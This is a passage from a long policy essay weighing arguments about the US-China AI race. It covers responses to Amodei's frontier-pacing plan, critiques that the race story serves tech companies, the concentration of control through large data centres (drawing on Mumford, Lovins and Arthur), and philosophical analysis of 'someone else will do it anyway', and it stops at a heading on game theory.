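Leavy called the plan a gift to China, but the Chinese reception was hostile. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper was attacking the chip controls as much as the pacing, so its hostility doesn't prove that a slowdown would be safe for the United States, but it suggests that Amodei's second and third steps conflict. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign a deal that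 keeps it permanently in second place, so he wants the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling to push China towards a mutual deal.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He meant that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep newcomers out. The charge has some merit, because an audit that Anthropic can easily afford might put a start-up out of business. But Amodei aims his rules at frontier developers, and most start-ups build on other companies' models. The waiting period would mainly bind whichever company had just taken the lead, which gives its competitors time to catch up. Sacks's charge fits OpenAI's plan better, because under that plan the leading companies would agree among themselves on how far anyone may go.

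### Calling for restraint from the front

Other critics think Amodei has no standing to ask for restraint. Four days before the September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Goertzel (2026) accuses Amodei of designing his appeal to fail in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models as of early November.

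Amodei defends staying at the front with the idea of a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some recruits choose the company for that reason. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On the day Anthropic announced the idea of admitting evaluators, OpenAI promised to admit them too, which is a good example of the effect he describes. But Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far too low to justify the racing that comes with it.

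Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects to the plan itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so he thinks the United States should pause now and negotiate hard with China. If China proved determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

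Goertzel's accusation is about motive. Outsiders can't easily check it, and even if it is true, it doesn't make the waiting period a worse rule. Karpf's question about who should set the pace matters more. Amodei partly conceded the point in November, when he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A law would bind Anthropic whatever its motives, but until there is one, Anthropic decides how long its own pauses last.

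### Terms for a building site

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up one argument for restraint as "smooth AI is fast AI", meaning that AI development gets further in the end if it goes slowly enough to avoid upsets. People who want conditions on data centres make much the same argument.

Jacqueline Cartier, a corporate and legislative strategist, set out a national version in the Washington Examiner's *Stalling on AI helps China. Unchecked growth shifts the bill to families* (2026). Cartier fully accepts that holding back construction without a strategy would help China. But the federal government has already sped up permits by executive order, while developers' duties remain voluntary, as in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on power costs. Cartier would write four duties into law:

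- **Disclosure:** developers that use fast-track permits report their electricity use, water use and backup generation in near real time.
- **Payment:** developers pay for the power generation, grid upgrades and water recycling that their buildings need.
- **Security:** auditors check ownership, supply chains, custody of chips and distance from military sites before construction starts.
- **A bond:** developers put up money in advance to convert or clear the site if the data centre becomes obsolete.

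Cartier notes that households see the costs of a data centre on a bill but can't easily see the benefits. A shopper, for example, doesn't notice when an AI system blocks a fraudulent payment. People therefore have a reason to oppose a data centre that may benefit them, and they can stop it because the developer needs local permits. If the developer pays the visible costs, many neighbours lose their main reason to fight it. The bond similarly eases the fear that a town will end up with an empty warehouse. That fear is reasonable when federal forecasts of data centres' share of American electricity in 2030 range as widely as 9.5% to 15.3%.

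The approach is meant to avoid a backlash like the one over the Stratos Project in Utah. Still, Stratos can go ahead, so its developer may feel that moving quickly was the right choice. Cartier gives no example of a place where binding terms got a data centre built sooner, and some opponents would refuse one on any terms. The case is strongest for conditions with a known cost, such as a bond, which a developer can budget for. A condition that officials can reinterpret at each hearing could delay a project as long as a lawsuit would.

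A county that sets terms alone also risks losing the project, and its tax revenue, to a neighbour that sets none. An AI company that slows down by itself faces the same difficulty. Cartier's remedy, which resembles Amodei's, is to put the duties in national law so that a developer can't escape them by moving.

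## The case that the race story serves the companies that tell it

People who want to build first and people who want conditions or a slower pace mostly agree that the United States is in a race with China. Other critics think the race is largely a story that American technology companies profit from and have helped to spread.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, made this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China talk about AI. He therefore concludes that the idea of a contest between the US and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He does see a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quote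 him at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

A company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. Whether the race story serves American companies therefore depends on what they say, ask for and get. Whether it is false is a separate question, which depends on what Chinese officials and companies are trying to do.

Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) applies the argument to data centres. The environmental campaign group calls the race "a convenient lie for Big Tech" and argues that American companies need enormous data centres only because they are chasing AGI, while Chinese developers concentrate on robots and other products that need less compute. This goes too far, because the same buildings also run the chatbots and business software that people already use. If American companies are really racing one another,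 they would also want the data centres even if nobody had ever mentioned China, which is awkward for the critics. The story could still change how willingly officials and neighbours let them build.

### Tracing who tells it

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the race story. Lu's history in *Transformer* draws heavily on the paper and gives a good idea of its method. Lu collects occasions when company leaders invoked China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress, and sets them beside what the speakers wanted, the contracts they won and their ties to officials. David Sacks, for example, had invested in Palantir, Meta and Amazon before he advised President Trump on AI.

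A history like this can show that a speaker had an interest in the race story and that companies told it early. In 2017, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. But a history can't easily show what the story caused. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, while Palantir and the AI company Scale AI pressed for more, arguing that China was a threat. The war in Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT also fell in those years, and either could explain a bigger budget. A collection of cases also can't show how often companies asked for the same things without mentioning China.

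*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines recurring themes in the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found that industry witnesses were the first to link lightly regulated AI to American values, and that several senators then did the same. Sam Altman made the link by talking about small businesses. The researchers thought this odd because the industry's largest companies buy start-ups or hire away their founders.

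The order of speaking suggests that witnesses influenced senators, but a senator who repeats a witness's point may have believed it for years, and senators choose their witnesses. By May 2025, senators hardly needed a witness to make the point for them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both saying at a Senate hearing that they wanted to beat China.

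Other researchers give companies a smaller role. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that state actors and policy pundits largely drove the framing. CSET's count of articles likewise put the Senate and the Pentagon alongside the technology sector. Even the AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of the industry, named both technology companies and the defence establishment as the loudest voices in 2019. Companies probably amplified a story that many officials already tended to believe.

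### What they asked for

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Lu's cases include requests for money, contracts, votes and freedom from rules.

In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Lu cites. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. This case is damaging because intelligence officials are unusually well placed to check whether a rival has a huge secret project, but it rests on only one official's judgement.

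Mark Zuckerberg gave his 2018 warning to the Senate while answering for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He was therefore arguing against restrictions when Facebook was most likely to face them. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Lu calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind about China, or his company's prospects there may have changed. He has kept to the later view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an essay from August 2026 in which he favoured "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

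Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* on 21 January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He was presumably counting only government money, since American companies far outspend Chinese ones.

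The American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and let China surge ahead. Viewers could not tell from the group's name that a company subject to those laws funded it.

That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

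Companies tell investors the race story too. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Palantir sells software to militaries and has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. In a manifesto the company published in 2026, its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote that America's adversaries would not pause to debate military technology: "They will proceed" (quoted in Public Seminar, 2026). This is the first step of the race argument almost word for word, and Palantir profits if the Pentagon accepts it.

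### How the story protects a company

In *AI Arms Race 2.0* (2025), the AI Now Institute argues that talk of a race shields companies from regulation, because it makes a call for accountability look like an attack on the national interest. Normally a legislator weighs what a rule would cost a company against what it would do for the public. If the company can present those costs as a loss to the country, the rule's supporters have to prove that it would not help China, which is hard, and they may also have to defend their loyalty. AI Now reports that opponents used this argument against a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust bills.

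In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. Kelly said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Kevin O'Leary, of the Stratos Project, said that China was funding the movement against data centres. Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims, according to Food & Water Watch.

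Some rules would help Chinese companies, and a legislator can reasonably ask how much. Accusing critics of disloyalty makes that question harder to answer, because it shifts the debate from the rule to the critics.

A company can also gain protection by becoming indispensable. Governments have rescued banks that were "too big to fail" because they feared for the whole economy. AI Now argues that the race makes AI companies "too strategically important" to fail. A government that regards a company's models as national assets buys them for its armed forces and helps the company find land and power. It then has good reason not to fine the company heavily or let it collapse, and the company can use this to bargain. According to AI Now, OpenAI has threatened to relocate if it does not get enough support from Washington. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025)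 draws on a theory from international political economy which predicts that states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by constraining them.

The government gets fewer restrictions on military uses of AI in return. OpenAI changed its usage policy in January 2024 to allow military uses, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work a year later, despite protests from its staff. But strategic importance doesn't guarantee that a company gets its way. The whole build-out depends on Nvidia's chips, yet US export controls have closed a huge market to the company. AI Now admits that the race has become a "double-edged sword" for such firms. Its argument therefore works better as a warning about what officials may do in a crisis than as a description of how they have always behaved.

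### How a false race could become a real one

Believing there is a race can also start one. Suppose Chinese leaders mainly want AI to make their factories more productive, but American officials believe China is racing for dominance and cut off its supply of advanced chips. The Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to keep their country down, and they start to treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. American officials take this as confirmation of their original belief, though nobody has had to lie. Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma when each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

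*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early warning that both an AI race and the rhetoric about one are dangerous. The risks it lists include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race story becomes widely accepted.

There is some evidence that this is happening. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation drive each other. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that Biden's chip controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, whose first line says the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. She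 told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

All this is also what one would expect if China had been racing from the start. A country that already wanted to lead would also respond to chip controls by developing its own chips. In 2017, five years before the controls, China's State Council announced its aim of leading the world in AI. That plan was about AI in general rather than AGI, so Ó hÉigeartaigh could still be right about the stronger versions of the story.

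If he is right about the mechanism, though, calling the race a fiction becomes less useful with time, because once the rival has responded, policymakers have to deal with the response however the contest began. Some critics avoid this difficulty by accepting that nations will compete over AI but objecting to treating the competition as an arms race. Verity Harding takes this position in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge. In the same collection, the historian Lawrence Freedman writes that domestic pressures can lock states into such contests as much as real strategic need can.

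Investors can have a similar effect at home. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", meaning an imagined technology that seems credible because it comes from scientists and engineers. People put money and work into it, which may help make it real.

### What a speaker's interest can prove

A company that profits from fear of a race has an interest in warning of one. That interest makes the warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that China is racing, and that a company would warn of a race 90% of the time if there were one and 60% of the time if there were not. Hearing the warning should then raise that person's estimate to 60%. If the company would give the warning 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 50%. Critics who treat a company's profits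 as a reason to think there is no race are mistaken, because the warning doesn't lower the estimate in either case.

Better evidence comes from people with less at stake and from looking at China directly. The historian Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers (Ferguson 2026). He agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh about the companies but thinks the countries are racing too. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself wrote with Cave in 2018 that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's ambitions for global leadership.

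Many of the speakers are probably sincere. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior officials brought up China in every background conversation and were "unusually blunt in private", a remark Amadori and colleagues quote. People who don't believe a story tend to drop it in private. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund manages more than $1.5 billion and bets on the build-out he called for. Critics often cite the fund as a sign of his interest, but it also suggests that he believes his forecast, since people usually believe the forecasts they put money on. Rendall and colleagues think that some who tell the story believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat deliberately. They compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competition overstated foreign dangers. Even sincere speakers can be wrong, and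 a financial interest in the story makes it easier for them to believe.

The critics have interests too. Food & Water Watch wants a national moratorium on new data centres, and its article ends by asking readers to support a bill for one. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving once gave OpenAI $30 million. It also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which Lu names among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Lu is therefore criticising organisations that share a funder with *Transformer*, which is some sign of independence. Anyone who dismisses Wang's warning because of Scale's contracts should also dismiss Food & Water Watch's article because of its campaign, and applying that rule consistently would exclude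 most sources.

The companies want different things from the race. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia opposes them, as does the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. David Sacks sides with Nvidia, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy Nvidia's chips, so each company's version of the race suits its business, though the two may honestly disagree about which race matters. The AI Now Institute notes that Nvidia also coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workers. A government that fears depending on American platforms may build its own data centres, probably with Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can profit from other countries'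 fear of falling behind as well as from America's.

The industry therefore seems unlikely to be telling a single story for a single purpose. The government has not been consistent either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China on certain conditions.

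## The case that large-scale building concentrates control, whoever wins

People who make the race argument care a great deal which country's companies own the data centres. Some critics worry more about the size of the buildings and how few firms can afford them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that the push to put AI into every product lets companies "concentrate power in a way we've never seen before". According to Common Dreams' *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech*, either country's approach to AI will leave citizens "increasingly disempowered".

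That treats the two outcomes as more alike than they are. Americans can sue a company or vote for someone who will regulate it, while Chinese citizens have much less recourse against their state. So a person could agree that both countries are concentrating control and still care who wins. But the critics' argument doesn't require the outcomes to be equally bad. If large-scale building takes control away from the public, it harms even the country that wins.

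### Mumford's bargain

The idea is older than the AI industry. Historian Lewis Mumford's *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) argued that two kinds of technology have coexisted since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production directed by the craftsman or farmer, even when it uses machines. It is fairly weak but adaptable and durable. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work armies and bureaucracies, which Mumford saw as machines made of human parts. These could build pyramids and feed cities, but they were fragile because the people in them sometimes disobeyed and most of the population still lived in farming villages that resisted the system.

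Mumford thought automation had removed the problem of disobedience. He called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age". He argued that authority now lay in the system rather than in a king, and that even the managers and scientists were trapped in it. If he was right, changing the owners would make little difference.

Mumford argued that people consent to the system because it offers everyone a "magnificent bribe" of food, transport, medical care and entertainment, in quantities that only a few people used to enjoy. In return, they must want only what it provides and take it in the form and amount the system requires. Mumford accepted that the goods were real. He wanted to keep them but cut the system back until people could intervene in it and use it for their own purposes.

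Some recent writers have extended this line of thought. Zachary Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, argues that digital technology has moved from the bribe towards "blackmail", which suggests a penalty for refusing rather than a reward for joining. Flaccavento (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Just the Tip of the Iceberg*, draws on Ivan Illich, who feared growing dependence on new technologies and the people who control them. Flaccavento sees rural data centres as part of a wider pattern of extraction.

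Mumford's theory is hard to test. If people resist a large system, he can say that it oppresses them, and if they like it, he can say that it has bribed them. He also gave no measure of how large is too large.

### Winner and Lovins on scale

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) quotes Mumford and tries to make the claim more precise. Winner argued that a design can settle a dispute in one group's favour, whether or not anyone intends it. The mechanical tomato harvester, for example, was too expensive for small farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. He thought that some other technologies require a particular kind of authority, or at least suit it much better than other kinds. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command, while solar power is compatible with local control but doesn't guarantee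 it. Critics should therefore ask for new owners or rules when a design happens to favour large companies, but these can't do much about a technology that only works under central control.

Amory Lovins wrote *Energy Strategy* (1976) while working as a physicist for the environmental group Friends of the Earth. The paper contrasted a "hard" energy path of large coal and nuclear stations with a "soft" path that combined efficiency with renewable sources matched to each use in size and location. Much of his case was about cost. Roughly half of an electricity bill went on the fixed costs of distribution, such as lines, transformers and meter readers. Small systems near their users avoid many of these costs. They also take less time to build, so a mistaken forecast of demand does less damage, and they can benefit from mass production. Lovins estimated that a factory could adapt car engines into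 diesel generators for less than $40 per kilowatt, about a tenth of the cost of a central power station.

He cared at least as much about the politics. He wrote that large energy systems benefit suburbs and impose their social costs on rural people with less political influence, and that choosing sites for them "pits central authority against local autonomy". He thought the hard and soft paths excluded each other, because the hard path would use up the money, skills and political will that the soft path needed.

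Lovins also responded to an early argument similar to the race argument. Supporters of nuclear exports said that if the United States didn't sell reactors, others would. He replied that other governments relied on American political support to justify their own nuclear programmes, so an American withdrawal could change what they did.

His forecast was fairly accurate on efficiency but less so on supply. In 2012 RMI, the energy institute he co-founded, wrote that the United States used half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of productivity, close to the level in his soft-path graph, but still relied on fossil fuels. Even solar power, which mass production has made cheap, now comes largely from big solar farms connected to the grid.

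Lovins has mostly made the economic argument about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) called AI's future electricity needs "wildly uncertain", partly because AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year. He warned of a "12-figure overbuild", meaning at least $100 billion, and wanted the likely beneficiaries to carry the risk. In Canary Media, he and Justin Locke added that national policy was reinforcing a "gas lock-in", which could leave customers paying for underused power stations long after the AI boom. These arguments don't imply that data centres must be small. In 1976 Lovins objected to heating houses with electricity, which he compared to cutting butter with a chainsaw, but he listed electronics among the uses that required it.

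### How lock-in works

Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology or supplier costs so much that users stay even when they would prefer another. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, explained how this can happen without anyone making a foolish choice. Arthur had developed the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Its main assumption is that a technology improves as more people adopt it.

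Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 6 and gains 2:

1. The first user chooses A, because 10 is more than 6.
2. Engineers learn from that use and improve A, so it is worth 11 to the next user. Nobody has used B, so it is still worth 6.
3. Each later user faces a wider gap and also chooses A.
4. After ten adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next user. B would have been worth 26 if the first ten people had chosen it.

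Everyone now has the worse technology, but a person who switched alone would get 6 instead of 20.

Arthur then let users differ. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Before anyone has adopted either technology, people who prefer B value it at *b* and A at *a*. Each adoption adds *s* to a technology's value, so people who prefer B will choose A once its lead in adopters exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. If *b* is 20, *a* is 10 and *s* is 1, A needs a lead of 11. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead can only grow. Chance will eventually give one technology such a lead, but even an observer who knows everyone's preferences can't predict which. Small taxes or subsidies may not reverse the result.

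Nuclear power may be a real case of lock-in. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) found that light-water reactors, which experts considered inferior, came to dominate the market largely because the US Navy had developed them early for submarines. By the time the alternatives were ready, light water was entrenched. Technology companies also learned from Arthur. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, later chair of the national AI commission, on his time at Sun Microsystems: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas".

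In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis question whether markets make errors that people could have recognised and corrected at the time. They dispute the usual examples, the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder, noting that VHS tapes could record for longer than tapes for its rival, Betamax. Arthur's basic model also assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies or sets their prices. A company with a better product could sell it at a loss until enough people had adopted it, though a rich incumbent could also cut its prices.

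Anyone who objects to data centres because of lock-in should therefore be able to name the better alternative that the data centres are shutting out. They also need an argument about ownership, because lock-in by itself gives nobody control. Arthur's first example was an island where drivers settle on one side of the road, and no company profits from that.

### Zhang on local opposition

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in 2026 that Americans have had little influence over how companies train AI systems, which products they release or how they automate office work. She described challenging a data centre as "one of the few forms of leverage" Americans have. Companies usually need local permits to build a data centre, but not to release a model.

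Zhang also thinks that opposition makes developers answer questions they might otherwise avoid, such as who will use a data centre and what will happen if it doesn't earn enough. She cites China as a warning. In 2022, its state planner launched a project to move computing from the crowded east to the west, which has cheaper land and energy. But chatbots and financial services need fast responses, so companies can't easily run them from far away. Wind and solar power in the west are intermittent, and storage is expensive. Local governments kept subsidising new projects anyway, and many data centres now run well below capacity.

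She adds that slower deployment would give workers and institutions more time to adapt. She concedes that the opposition could go too far and leave the United States without the computing capacity it needs to compete.

Her point about demand is most convincing where the public shares the risk, as in Utah, where the state agency cut the Stratos Project's energy tax. If developers and their lenders would bear the whole loss, they already have a strong reason to ask who will use the building. Residents mostly object to noise, water use and higher bills. These objections have little to do with demand, so they might stop a data centre near a city that would have been busy, while one that will sit idle is built in the desert.

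How much leverage people gain by blocking data centres depends on what they ask for. Astra Taylor and Saul Levin, in The Guardian's *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech* (2026), want to block them to demand democratic control of AI. But a developer can often satisfy a county by using less water, or move to the next county, without giving up any control over its models. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, welcome the local debates but worry that focusing on buildings obscures the companies' concentrated power. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the land-use fights a proxy for broader anxiety about AI and counts dozens of projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. That is probably enough to get the industry's attention, but a county can only refuse a site, while a state or Congress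 could demand rules for AI in exchange for permits.

### Moratoria, public ownership and smaller systems

The most popular remedy is a moratorium, a temporary halt to new construction. *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, by the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, reports that towns or counties in at least fourteen states had imposed one by early 2026. More than 200 groups and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a nationwide one, and some state legislators have since proposed their own. A moratorium gives officials time to write rules. It also leaves every existing data centre with its present owner, and may make those buildings more valuable because competitors can't build more.

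Public ownership or direction would leave the buildings large but change who decides how to use them. Schneier and Sanders have argued elsewhere that governments should build AI models as an alternative to corporate ones. The Climate and Community Institute's *Data Center Energy Demand Should be Contested* describes electricity as a collective resource and the choice of who may use it as political. The institute asks whether the country should expand the grid for homes, industry and transport or for technology companies' profits. Neither proposal would have satisfied Mumford, since a ministry can run a system as centralised as a corporation's. China's underused data centres also suggest that state planners may listen no more closely to local people than companies do.

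A third group would change the systems themselves. RMI applies the soft path to data centres and wants engineers to cut waste and make energy systems flexible before anyone adds supply. That could greatly reduce the number of new power stations, but it could still leave Google or Microsoft in charge of the computing. People who also want to shift control would run smaller models on machines that users or towns own. These remedies can conflict. For example, a national moratorium would stop a government from building a large public data centre.

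### The case for large systems

Electricity grids are the best counterexample to the claim that large systems take control away from the public. Suppose two towns each need 100 megawatts at their busiest hour and 60 when the other is busiest. Separately they need 200 megawatts of generating capacity, but if they share a grid they need 160, and each can help the other when a power station fails. Shared data centres bring similar savings, since chips that a small firm would leave idle at night can serve someone in another time zone. Training a frontier model also takes many thousands of closely linked chips, which are much harder to coordinate across small sites.

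Large grids did not put electricity beyond public control, either. In 1907, American states began setting up commissions that regulated private utilities' prices and made them serve the customers in their territory. Only about one farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, when the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives to build lines that private companies thought unprofitable. Twenty years later, nearly every farm had it. Members elected the cooperatives' boards, though the power often came from large, distant stations. Lovins also allowed for a mixture of sizes, and thought a neighbourhood's shared solar heating could be cheaper than a separate system for each house.

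This history supports large systems with strong regulation. Most AI platforms have no comparable duty to serve everyone at a regulator-approved price. Comparing large data centres to the grid is therefore a good answer to Mumford, but a weak case for the light regulation that usually goes with the race argument.

Local control can also harm people. American suburbs have long used zoning to keep out cheaper housing, and with it poorer people. The Climate and Community Institute, which wants people to contest data centres' demand for power, reports that a proposal for a Meta data centre and renewable power in Alabama has given opponents of renewables an opening to seek a statewide ban on large solar farms. In California, people are resisting battery projects because the batteries might power future data centres. Many of the people who would benefit from the solar farms and batteries live elsewhere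 and have no vote in the local decision. Mumford defined democracy as "giving final authority to the whole, rather than the part", and by that definition a county should not have the final authority to block a battery its region needs.

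## When "they will do it anyway" is a good reason

The race argument starts from the claim that the rival will build no matter what we do. People have long defended weapons research and arms sales in the same way, and Amory Lovins encountered the argument from supporters of nuclear exports in 1976. Philosophers have asked whether it can justify one person's choice, and game theorists what it implies when both sides can use it.

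### George and his replacement

In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to work, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will push the research harder.

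A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that Williams objected to how utilitarians reach this answer, especially to "what sort of considerations come into finding the answer". He did not say that the answer itself was wrong. For a utilitarian, George is as responsible for research he fails to slow down as for research he carries out. Williams thought there was a basic difference between what I do and what other people do. He also thought that nobody can live by convictions that he is ready to drop whenever the utilitarian calculation changes.

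People have used the argument in much worse cases. Before he advised the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer, Hans Globke helped to codify the Nazis' Nuremberg racial laws. According to *The Private Conscience and Legitimate Authority*, his defenders claimed that if he had not taken on the job, someone else would have done it with greater enthusiasm. Nobody could check this, and his defenders badly wanted it to be true.

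Jonathan Glover defended a more consequentialist view in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His examples included British arms sales to South Africa, so he meant the question to apply to countries as well as chemists. He noted that the excuse, if it worked, would also cover a hired killer, since someone else can always be found for the job. Even so, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he accepted that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. He thought such acts were rarer than people suppose, because people overlook side effects.

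A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead, while the other applicants probably don't choose jobs for their usefulness. A refusal on principle may also make the work a little less respectable among colleagues. Glover was especially interested in what he called spirals, in which each person's choice affects the next person's. When some people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. Williams doubted that such effects mattered much for George, who was too obscure to set a precedent. They matter far more for the United States, because the Chinese government watches what it does.

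Glover also argued that a contribution can matter even when it seems too small to count. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each plainly harms one villager. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but everyone still goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is the loss of one villager's lunch. By the same reasoning, one data centre among hundreds deserves a nonzero share of the credit for any American lead and of the blame for any harm the race does.

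He was less impressed by the question "what if everyone did that?" A state with nuclear-armed enemies might ask it, decide to disarm, and be destroyed because nobody else did. He was also wary of people who refuse to take part in an evil merely so that it does not come about through them, since others may suffer as a result. That worry is stronger for a government than for George, because officials who held back on principle would risk other people's safety as well as their own.

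On Glover's view, the claim that someone else will do it anyway excuses me only if that person really would act, would do at least as much harm, and would be kept out by my acting. If he would do much more harm, I may even be obliged to act. George's case meets all three conditions, the third because the laboratory has only one vacancy. An American data centre doesn't meet the third condition, because building it doesn't stop China from building its own. The analogy with George holds only if the race has a single prize, as in the version of the argument in which whoever reaches AGI first stays ahead for good.

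### Three games

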